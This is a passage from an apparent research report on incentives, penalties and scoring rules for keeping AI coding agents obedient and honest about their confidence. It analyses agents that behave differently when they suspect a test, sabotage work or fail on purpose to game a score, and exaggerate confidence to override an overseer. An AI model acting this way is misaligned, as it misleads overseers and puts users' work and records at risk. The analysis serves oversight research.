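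Suspecting a test can make an agent either more or less obedient. If it thinks the software is a mock-up, it may see no harm in breaking a rule it would follow in a real system, and the test will then make it look worse than it is.

If the penalty is a training signal, tests that are recognisable by their tidy files can produce the same split in behaviour. The agent loses reward for rewrites when the files look tidy and gains reward for them otherwise, so it can learn to avoid rewrites only when it sees tidy files, without forming any belief about whether someone is checking.

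The overseer can remove the clue by waiting until the work is done to choose what to inspect. If it picks 30% of finished repairs at random, the agent cannot tell from the task whether its repair will be inspected. If inspections always reveal forbidden rewrites, an agent that knows the 30% rate will obey when the fine is 2. But because the inspection comes after the repair, this method is better suited to repairs on modules that the overseer can restore from a copy than to repairs that might destroy customers' records.

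## Agents without coherent beliefs

The pessimistic coding agent underestimated what careful work achieves, but its beliefs were coherent. It had one probability for each result, and the overseer could work out a reward from these probabilities. Another agent might give a 70% chance that a module needs a rewrite in one conversation and a 45% chance that it doesn't in another, so no reward calculated from a single probability fits this agent.

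Being Bayesian requires four things:

- Probabilities add up. An agent that is 80% sure the module needs a rewrite is 20% sure that it doesn't.
- Updates depend on what the evidence implies, and not on its order or wording. Two independent logs lead to the same probability whichever one the agent reads first.
- Beliefs don't drift predictably. An agent that is 80% sure of the rewrite gives the diagnostic's error pattern a 28% chance. Seeing the pattern would lower its confidence to 57%, and not seeing it would raise it to 89%. The average, weighted by these chances, is 80% again. An agent that expected to end up at 70% on average should already be at 70%.
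- Choices match beliefs. If the agent cares only about points, at 80% it should be willing to stake 3 points on the rewrite to win 1.

### Drift and updating

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested for drift in models that learn a pattern from examples in their prompt. Their test applies to data whose order carries no information, such as coin flips. After n results, a Bayesian's predictions satisfy the martingale property:

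P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

for every k. A model that has seen 50 flips must give heads the same chance on flip 51 as on flip 150, averaged over the flips it imagines in between. Those imagined flips contain no new information, so a model whose average prediction changes has learned something from data it made up. Any system that ignores the order of the flips has this property, so a violation also shows that order matters to the model.

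Falck and colleagues gave models a sequence of 50 coin flips and had them continue it. When the models added 25 flips, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they added 100, more fell outside that range. The models, which also included Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3, are now old, and continuing a series of coin flips is unlike most of what agents do.

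In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer ordinary multiple-choice questions, each many times in a row with its earlier answers visible. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting it with five answers it had given independently removed most of the shift. A model whose average shifts isn't Bayesian, though a steady average doesn't prove that a model is. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned models with a penalty for this kind of inconsistency, and report much less of it with no loss of accuracy.

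In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026), Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned models to update correctly. Filbry, Melo and Gal, in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), question whether the newest models still need such help. They invented classes of proteins, gave models a prior and a series of experimental results, and compared the models' conclusions with those of Bayes' rule. Without reasoning, the models generally violated the rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could run code, they also came close to the right answers on problems with no exact formula.

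This is good evidence that current models can do the calculation when someone sets up the problem. But a coding agent reading a log has to supply more of the numbers itself, such as how often the error pattern occurs when a patch is the right repair.

### Answers that change with the question

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested what happens when models have to form more of the probabilities themselves. He used the law of total probability:

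P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

where the sum runs over the possible explanations z. The 28% chance of the error pattern comes from this law, with the two possible repairs as the explanations. In one kind of question, models read reports from news sources along with each source's track record. In separate conversations, they then gave the probability of the reported event, the probability that a certain source was careful, and the probability of the event if that source was careful or careless. Potash compared the direct answer with the one implied by the other answers. He measured the gap in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

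He also asked some questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". This let him separate gaps that appeared only in some wordings from gaps that persisted across all three.

| Model | Average gap | Variation with wording | Persistent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
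| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The last two columns come from a smaller set of questions and give more weight to large gaps, so the persistent gap can exceed the average gap. The persistent gaps for Claude Opus, Grok and GLM could be due to chance.

GLM and Gemini have the same average gap but need different remedies. Most of GLM's gap depends on how the question is worded, so averaging answers across several wordings would remove much of it. More of Gemini's gap persists across wordings, and it varies from question to question, so an overseer can't correct it by adding a fixed amount.

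Most models had gaps close to zero on simple calculations. The gaps were widest when a claim depended on several others and the evidence was expressed in words such as "usually". On these questions, which are closer to what a coding agent faces, the gap averaged 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

In every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this is automatic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be right. But an overseer can still use the gap as a warning sign when it doesn't know the truth.

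### Bets that always lose

Someone can exploit an agent whose probabilities for a claim and its negation don't add up to 1. Suppose an agent gives 0.7 to "needs a rewrite" and 0.45 to "doesn't need a rewrite". If a ticket for each claim pays 1 when the claim is true, the agent should be willing to buy the tickets for 0.7 and 0.45. It then spends 1.15 and gets back exactly 1. A set of bets that loses whatever happens is called a Dutch book.

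In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured incoherence by the largest profit that such bets guarantee per unit staked. The two tickets guarantee a profit of 0.15 on a stake of 2, or 0.075 per unit. This is also the smallest error that could explain the answers, because any coherent pair of probabilities differs from at least one of them by at least 7.5 percentage points.

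Fifteen models, in separate conversations, gave probabilities for 14 related events about a stock's return the next day. The average profit guaranteed by betting against their answers ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. To make Mistral's typical set of answers coherent, at least one probability would therefore have to change by about 20 points. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier errors between 0.197 and 0.216, although the more coherent models were usually more accurate.

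Irrelevant remarks could make GPT-OSS-120B about ten times as incoherent. One of the most harmful was a note from a user who admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%". Even if the model had reason to take the remark seriously, it should have adjusted all 14 answers consistently. Asking for all 14 probabilities in one message removed almost all of the incoherence. Asking each question five times and averaging the answers helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer every time to 95% of the questions.

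An overseer can therefore get more coherent answers by asking about the rewrite, the patch and the next log together. But those answers may not match the belief the agent acts on later, when it sees only the order.

The fourth requirement concerns those actions. Smolin and Wilder presented the same decision as a probability threshold, as penalties for the two kinds of error, and as a bet. They fitted their model of belief to choices in two of these versions and used it to predict choices in the third. For the most capable language models, its predictions ranked the cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in choices. The predictions were much worse for weaker language models.

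### What incoherence does to the obedience condition

Suppose the agent that answered 0.7 and 0.45 has a full share of the reward for success and no intrinsic motivation. The obedience condition sets the penalty at 2ν − 1. If the overseer uses the first answer, ν is 0.7 and the penalty has to be 0.4. If it uses the second, ν is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 and a penalty of 0.1 is enough. Using both answers without adjustment gives a penalty of 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25. The agent might then obey the order "apply the patch" but disobey "don't rewrite the module", though the two orders mean the same thing.

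The gap between the highest and lowest of these penalties grows with the agent's share, from 0.03 at a share of 0.1 to 0.3 at a full share. Measuring the agent's beliefs accurately therefore matters more when the reward for success is larger.

Current models are usually more coherent than this. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers by two different routes differ by 0.08 in log-odds on average. If a model with that gap is 80% sure by one route and less sure by the other, its second answer is 79%, and the penalty at a full share falls from 0.60 to 0.57. With Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap of 0.37, the second answer is 73% and the penalty is 0.47.

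Incoherence does more damage when the overseer infers the agent's belief from a forecast. Suppose the agent that is 80% sure of the rewrite gives the error pattern a 36% chance instead of 28%, which is too high by 0.37 in log-odds. The overseer concludes that the agent is only 60% sure, and sets the penalty at 0.2 when it should be 0.6.

Incoherence also weakens the argument that honest parties who openly disagree must have different priors. Aumann's theorem requires both parties to update by Bayes' rule, so an agent that updates differently can keep disagreeing with its overseer even if both started from the same prior and saw the same evidence.

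### A penalty that works for any belief

An overseer can avoid measuring the agent's belief by making the penalty for disobedience large enough. This is a new inference from Van den Steen's obedience condition, c ≥ (α + γ)(2ν − 1). Since ν is at most 1, the right-hand side is at most α + γ, the agent's whole stake in success. A penalty at least that large therefore secures obedience whatever ν is, provided it is certain to follow disobedience.

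The agent doesn't need probabilities to see that obeying is at least as good as disobeying. If the rewrite would work, obeying earns nothing and disobeying earns α + γ − c, which is zero or less. If the patch would work, obeying earns α + γ and disobeying loses c. An agent with incoherent beliefs therefore has no reason to disobey, as long as it can make this comparison. Llama 3.3 70B, however, did not act on such comparisons in Zaman and colleagues' bargaining game.

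The overseer also has to know the agent's whole stake, including any private benefit from disobeying.

The main drawback of the penalty is that the agent obeys even when the overseer is wrong. Suppose the agent is well calibrated and has a full share. In half of its disputes with the overseer it is 60% sure the rewrite will work, and in the other half it is 99% sure. A penalty of 0.5 makes it obey in the first half and rewrite in the second, and about 70% of the repairs work. A penalty of 1 makes it obey every time, even when it is 99% sure, and only about 21% of the repairs work.

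The bound still depends on one belief, the agent's estimate d of the probability of detection. The fine has to be at least (α + γ)/d, so no fine deters an agent that believes detection is impossible. If this estimate also changes with wording, the overseer has the same measurement problem again.

A similar bound holds for training rewards. In the log-odds formula, disobedience changes by (α(2p − 1) − c)/β, which can't be positive if c is at least α. If graders always apply a penalty this large, training to the optimum won't increase disobedience, however often the agent is right, but it may not reduce disobedience by much.

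### Agents with little regret

Economists have also designed incentives for agents about whose beliefs they assume very little. They assume instead that the agent learns from results well enough to have little regret, the difference between what it earned and what it could have earned by following a simple alternative rule. Over T tasks, regret against the best single action is

R = maxₐ Σ u(a, θₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, θₜ)

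where aₜ is the action the agent took in task t, θₜ is the state of the world in that task, and u is the agent's reward. An agent has no regret if R/T shrinks to zero as the number of tasks grows. Swap regret uses a stricter comparison, in which the alternative rule can replace each action with a different one.

Suppose the coding agent repairs 100 modules, and either a patch or a rewrite would work on each, but not both. It rewrites 60 modules and succeeds on 24, and it patches the other 40 and succeeds on 16, for a total of 40 successes. Always patching would have produced 36 + 16 = 52 successes, so its regret is 12. Patching whenever it rewrote and rewriting whenever it patched would have produced 36 + 24 = 60, so its swap regret is 20. An overseer can calculate both figures from the record without asking the agent what it believes.

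*Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (Collina, Roth and Shao, 2023) builds on a mechanism that Camara, Hartline and Johnsen proposed in 2020. Before each task, the overseer forecasts the state of the world, then chooses its contract as if both sides shared that forecast as their prior. The forecasts must be calibrated, and known methods achieve this even if an opponent picks the states. In the long run, the overseer does nearly as well as it would have with any fixed contract from a chosen set, accounting for how the agent would have responded to that contract.

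The guarantee depends on three assumptions in the 2020 version:

- The agent has almost no swap regret, or meets similar conditions.
- The agent doesn't know much more than the overseer about which states are coming.
- When two actions are nearly equal for the agent, they are also nearly equal for the overseer.

Full calibration is impractical when there are many states, because the number of forecasts to check grows exponentially. With 20 possible faults in a module, there are about a million. Collina and colleagues keep the work manageable by checking only whether the forecasts are unbiased for each combination of contract and response. For contracts that pay a fixed share of the result, they also remove the third assumption by choosing contracts under which near-ties don't matter to the overseer. They show that contracts with this property don't exist in every setting.

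A language model with fixed parameters and no memory between tasks doesn't generally meet the first assumption. If it always rewrites and succeeds 40% of the time, it makes 20 fewer successful repairs per 100 than it would by patching, and it doesn't improve with experience. It could have little regret only if its training had already taught it the right choice for the tasks it gets.

A model that keeps notes or continues to train could meet the assumption. The training formula multiplies the probability of each response by an exponential of its reward, which resembles multiplicative weights, a standard no-regret method. But that method keeps updating after every result, while developers usually stop training a model before they release it. The updating that Filbry and colleagues observed is encouraging, but staying consistent over about ten results is different from learning over thousands.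 An agent that deliberately does profitable work badly to get a better offer later also fails to meet the assumption.

The second assumption is a problem for a different reason, since people often use an agent because it knows more than they do. The guarantee also concerns averages over many tasks, so an agent can have almost no regret per task and still destroy customers' records once.

### Paying a fixed share

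A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share, like α in the obedience condition, of whatever it produces. Collina and colleagues report Carroll's 2015 result that a linear contract gives the best worst-case guarantee when the principal knows only some of the actions available to the agent.

Suppose working software from the coding agent is worth 1, and the overseer knows only that the agent can make a careful patch, which costs the agent 0.2 and works 80% of the time. If the agent receives half the value, the patch gives it 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.2 on average. The agent will choose an unknown action only if that gives it at least as much. Since no action has a negative cost, the unknown action must produce at least 0.4 on average, and the overseer keeps at least half of that, or 0.2. If the agent's share is α, the overseer keeps at least (1 − α)(0.8 − 0.2/α), and this minimum is highest when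 α is a half.

The overseer needs no prior over the agent's other actions, but the agent has to know what those actions achieve. Suppose success is worth 1, the agent receives half, and it finds a free shortcut that it thinks always works but that actually works 10% of the time. The agent takes the shortcut because it expects to receive 0.5, and the overseer keeps 0.05 on average. Giving the agent half also brings back the original problem with obedience when the agent thinks an order is mistaken.

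UK AISI points out a more serious limitation. Carroll's result assumes that the agent cannot severely harm the principal, for example through corporate sabotage, which is not a safe assumption for AI agents. Suppose a free shortcut works 90% of the time and otherwise destroys records worth 50. If the agent's pay can't fall below zero, it expects 0.45 from the shortcut and prefers it to the careful patch, while the overseer expects to lose 4.55. UK AISI asks which mechanism would be best if the principal had to weigh a lower probability of harm against a less useful model.

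UK AISI also asks how to predict the behaviour of agents with bounded rationality, meaning agents that can't work out the best choice. Much alignment research models this as a limit on computation. The institute asks whether behavioural economics or other approaches would give different predictions, for instance about debate, where AI systems argue for competing answers in front of a judge. It suggests studying cases in which the agent and the overseer are both limited, but the overseer much more so.

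The coherence tests suggest that limits on computation only partly explain incoherence. Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning and code greatly improved belief updating. But the models Potash tested all reasoned, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which used about 16,900 tokens (pieces of text) of reasoning per answer, was less coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol, which used 400. When a model reasoned for longer about one wording of a question than another, its answers were no more coherent. For GPT-OSS-120B, seeing the related questions together mattered far more for coherence than answering them repeatedly.

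### Whether a Bayesian model is still useful

People's probabilities are incoherent too, yet economists still use Bayesian models to predict what people do. Smolin and Wilder defend attributing beliefs to the most capable language models on the same grounds. In their tests, modeling belief with two numbers per case was not detectably better than using a single probability.

In 2025, Hadfield and Koh warned that researchers knew little about whether AI systems have stable beliefs or how they update them. The newer tests fill part of this gap, but mostly for short, separate questions. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether beliefs predict behaviour as well outside single decisions, which matters for the coding agent because its work consists of long series of decisions.

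To set a penalty, the overseer also needs to know how sure the agent is. It might know that the agent is surer of the rewrite for one module than for another, but not whether it is 60% or 80% sure. One solution is to add a margin. If the agent's answers to equivalent questions vary by up to 7 points around 80%, the overseer can set the penalty for 87%, which raises it from 0.60 to 0.74 at a full share. This loses less of the agent's judgement than a penalty equal to its whole stake.

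A margin based on ordinary questions can fail if someone picks wording to influence the agent. A user who wants the rewrite could try different remarks until one raises the agent's confidence above 87%. To set a safe margin, the overseer has to search for such remarks first, much as Andrews and Sarkar searched for the most profitable set of bets.

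## Rewarding honest statements of confidence

An overseer who bases a penalty on an agent's stated confidence, even one who adds a margin, assumes that the agent states its true confidence. An agent that gains from sounding sure may overstate it, and the overseer then loses useful information.

Suppose the overseer is 90% sure of the patch. The agent is well calibrated and has separate evidence, and both sides started at even odds. If the agent reports 60% confidence in the rewrite, the overseer should combine the evidence and be 86% sure of the patch, so it can go ahead with the patch. If the agent reports 90%, the combined evidence gives even odds, and another diagnostic is most useful. If the agent reports 99%, the rewrite is 92% likely to be right, and the overseer should let the agent decide. If the two sides instead have different priors, the report needn't change the overseer's mind,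 but it shows how large a penalty would be needed to make the agent obey.

Kaddour and colleagues describe a simple use for confidence estimates, in which an overseer sends work with a low estimated chance of success to human reviewers and accepts the rest. They warn that this is dangerous if the estimates are poorly calibrated, and the overconfidence they measured suggests that this would often be the case. In Bui's long coding sessions, agents similarly wrote their full private record of claims only when a quick check put their confidence below 90%.

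### Scoring rules that make honesty pay

A scoring rule sets the reward for reporting a given confidence in a claim, depending on whether the claim turns out to be true. The rule is proper if an agent maximizes its expected score by reporting the probability it believes. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

The Brier score, the squared error used earlier to measure calibration, becomes a strictly proper reward when subtracted from 1:

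reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Suppose the agent believes the claim has probability p. It expects 1 − (1 − c)² with probability p and 1 − c² with probability 1 − p. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

expected reward = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The agent's report affects only the last term, which is zero when c = p and lowers the reward otherwise. An agent that is 80% sure of the rewrite expects a reward of 0.84 if it reports 80% and about 0.82 if it reports 95%.

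Some reasonable-looking rules reward an agent for overstating its confidence. Suppose an agent reports confidence c in a claim, and Y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between c and Y, an agent that is 80% confident expects 0.68 from reporting 80% and 0.80 from reporting 100%, so it maximizes its expected reward by claiming certainty.

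As with outcome rewards, p is the agent's belief if the agent plans around the score, but it is how often the agent is actually right if the score is a training signal. Training on the score therefore also pushes an overconfident agent towards an accurate statement of its confidence.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Many tests and training rewards give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that "I don't know" is then never the best answer. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. They give this as one reason why language models state plausible falsehoods. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

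"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for expressing doubt. One of the nine was SWE-bench, where a coding agent that stops and says it is unsure scores the same as one that submits a broken patch.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). An agent with probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 50%, an error costs 1 point, and an agent that is 70% sure should answer because it expects 0.4. With a threshold of 90%, an error costs 9 points, and the same agent expects to lose 2, so it should abstain. (For a threshold of 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

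Kalai and colleagues want the penalty for wrong answers stated because a model needs that information to adjust how cautiously it answers. They also want the penalty in the main benchmarks, since a separate test of honesty has little influence if every leaderboard rewards guessing. They repeat the case in a 2026 journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Their argument shows what the grading rewards, but not how much of models' overconfidence the grading causes.

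### Adding confidence to the training reward

A training reward can ask for the confidence itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models give an answer and a confidence q, and rewarded them with

R = Y − (q − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model does best by reporting q = p, which leaves p², and then by choosing the answer with the largest p. It therefore has no reason to give up accuracy to make its confidence easier to get right.

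This reward is closely related to the exams with stated penalties. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that averaging such exams over many thresholds produces a proper scoring rule, if a model counts as answering whenever its stated confidence q exceeds the threshold t. If threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), a correct answer earns 2q − q² in total and a wrong one loses q², the same as under Damani and colleagues' reward.

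Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They trained another copy on mathematics. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

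| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, with confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, with confidence term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The new reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. When the researchers prompted the HotpotQA model trained on correctness alone to do this analysis, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence term had a calibration error of 0.09 even without such an analysis.

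The last column matters most for an agent in an unfamiliar situation, where the overseer has no record to check its confidence against. An error of 0.21 is less than half the error left by ordinary training, but an agent with that error could still claim 90% confidence and be right 69% of the time. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be correct, a form of incoherence described earlier.

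#### Getting the weight wrong

A developer who cares more about calibration might give the confidence term a larger weight, k. If a model has probability p of answering correctly and reports that confidence honestly, its expected reward is p − kp(1 − p). If it instead gives a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero, its reward is 0, which is higher whenever p is below 1 − 1/k. With a weight of 1, failing on purpose is never better, but with a weight of 2 it is better on every question the model has less than a 50% chance of getting right.

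Tan and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with missing sources, comparing a weight of 2 with a reward for correctness alone. With the weight of 2, accuracy fell from 21% to 10% on the hardest questions and from 63% to 53% on the easiest. On one set of mathematics problems, the model solved almost none, when it would otherwise have solved 39% to 53% depending on difficulty. Some trained models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. The same weight did no noticeable harm on another set of mathematics problems, so a reward that favors failure does not always produce it. With a weight of 1, accuracy mostly stayed close to that of ordinary training.

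Even a safe weight can make learning harder. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which studies agents that use tools, notes that when the stated confidence is zero, correct and wrong answers both earn 0, the lowest reward for a correct answer and the highest for a wrong one. A model that has learned to state zero confidence therefore gains nothing by answering correctly unless it also raises its stated confidence. The paper proposes a reward that gives every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong one at most 0.

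*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that the training goals of accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident and its more confident answers are more often right. Reinforcing correct answers then also reinforces the confidence that comes with them, while calibration requires that confidence to fall. This doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' theorem, which describes the best policy, not how training reaches it.

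### Confidence during a long task

A coding agent takes dozens of steps before anyone knows whether the software works, and several steps may be reasonable at any point. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, therefore had an agent state at every step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. When the attempt ended, a scoring rule compared each statement with the result.

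The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores through text. The agent completed about 20% of its tasks before and after training. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on which of four versions of the reward it received. (Each version added a term that affected how widely confidence was spread, so none tested the Brier score alone.)

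As Hathidara points out, much of this improvement came from the agents learning how rarely they succeed. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that reported 5.7% at every step would have a calibration error near zero and a Brier error of 0.057 × 0.943 = 0.054. The trained agents' Brier errors were between 0.044 and 0.054, so over all steps they did little better than an agent that always reported 5.7%.

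The early steps give better evidence that the agent's confidence reports contain useful information. Among the 10% of early steps at which the agent was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66% after training. A control agent, trained only to state its confidence in the right format, didn't improve. Before training, the agent usually expressed no opinion at the first step. In one check, it reported exactly 50% confidence on all 64 tasks. After training, its first report distinguished some of the tasks it would complete from those it would fail.

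However, the agent did not get better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An overseer could use the agent's confidence to decide which tasks to give to someone else, but not to notice that a particular attempt had gone wrong. Kaddour and colleagues found a similar weakness in much stronger models. In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, Hathidara's training did improve comparisons between attempts at the same task over the first three steps, but not over the whole attempt.

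### When the report decides who gets their way

In all these experiments, the stated confidence affected only the agent's score. If the overseer also uses it to make decisions, the agent has another reason to report one number rather than another.

In an example invented for this report, the overseer normally has the agent apply a patch, but lets it rewrite the module if it reports at least 90% confidence in the rewrite. The agent believes the rewrite has a 70% chance of working and the patch a 30% chance, and it receives a share of 0.5 if the software works. If it reports 70%, it has to apply the patch, and its expected share is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If it reports 90%, it can rewrite the module, and its expected share is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so it expects to gain 0.2 by exaggerating.

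The overseer also applies a Brier score to the report. Claiming 90% instead of 70% lowers the agent's expected reward by (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 for each unit of weight on the score. The agent therefore has reason to be honest only if the weight is above 0.2/0.04 = 5.

An agent with belief p and share α gains α(2p − 1) by reaching the 90% threshold and loses (0.9 − p)² per unit of weight. The weight needed to offset this gain rises quickly as p approaches 90%.

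| Agent's real confidence | Gain from claiming 90% | Loss per unit of weight | Weight needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 5 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 |
| 89% | 0.39 | 0.0001 | 3,900 |

No finite weight keeps every agent honest, because an agent just below the threshold can cross it by exaggerating slightly. With a weight of 50, any agent that is more than 82% sure claims at least 90%. An overseer who knows the share and the weight can allow for this by raising the threshold. If the overseer requires a report of 98.9%, only agents that are at least 90% sure will gain by exaggerating enough to reach it. With a weight below 40, the penalty for exaggerating is too small for this to work, even if the overseer requires a report of 100%.

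Reducing the agent's share also helps. At a share of 0.1, the agent that is 70% sure gains only 0.04 by exaggerating, and a weight above 1 is enough to deter this. A large reward for success thus makes an agent harder to command and less trustworthy about how sure it is.

The same incentive can arise in training even if the agent has no plan to deceive. If rewrites succeed in 70% of these disputes and the weight is below 5, reports of 90% confidence receive more reward on average than reports of 70%, so training reinforces the 90% reports.

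A weight above 5 is more than ten times the agent's share, far above the level at which the agent can gain by failing on purpose. This matters only if the agent can affect what it forecasts. Suppose the overseer scores the agent's confidence that its own repair will work. An agent that is 70% sure expects to gain 0.35 from success but lose 5 × 0.21 = 1.05 on the score, so it does better by deliberately breaking the software and reporting zero confidence. If the overseer instead scores the agent's forecast of which repair the module needs, the agent can't change the answer, so sabotage gains it nothing. An overseer who needs a heavy weight should therefore score claims about facts the agent can't affect, or ask copies of the agent that have no stake in the decision.

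### What an honest report leaves open

An agent can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong in most of its disputes with the overseer. Suppose it judges 100 modules, reports 80% confidence in each judgment, and gets 80 right. It gets 72 right of the 80 on which the overseer agrees, but only 8 of the 20 on which the overseer disagrees. Its confidence matches its accuracy overall, but it is right in only 40% of disputes. The overseer should therefore keep a separate record for disputes, though even that record can't show whether the agent is right in a particular one.

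The confidence an agent states may also differ from the confidence it acts on. Bui cites Pal and colleagues (2025) on this point, and so measured what agents did to the code as well as how accurate their stated confidence was. A scoring rule rewards only the stated confidence, so training could produce an agent that reports 60% but acts as if it were certain. The overseer therefore also has to compare the agent's reports with its choices.

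A score can be no more accurate than the check it is based on. In the earlier case, rewrites worked in 40% of disputes but passed the tests in 70%, so training on test results would teach the agent to report 70% confidence.

The overseer often has no result to check. If it applies the patch, a success doesn't show whether the rewrite would have worked too. If the overseer can score only the rewrites it allows, reports below 90% are never scored, and the agent has no reason to make them accurate. The overseer can instead try both repairs on a copy of the software in one dispute out of ten, chosen at random after the agent has reported, and multiply the score by ten. The agent then expects to lose as much by misreporting as if the overseer checked every dispute. This works for a fault that shows up in a day of testing, but not for a claim that a rewrite will be easier to maintain in five years.
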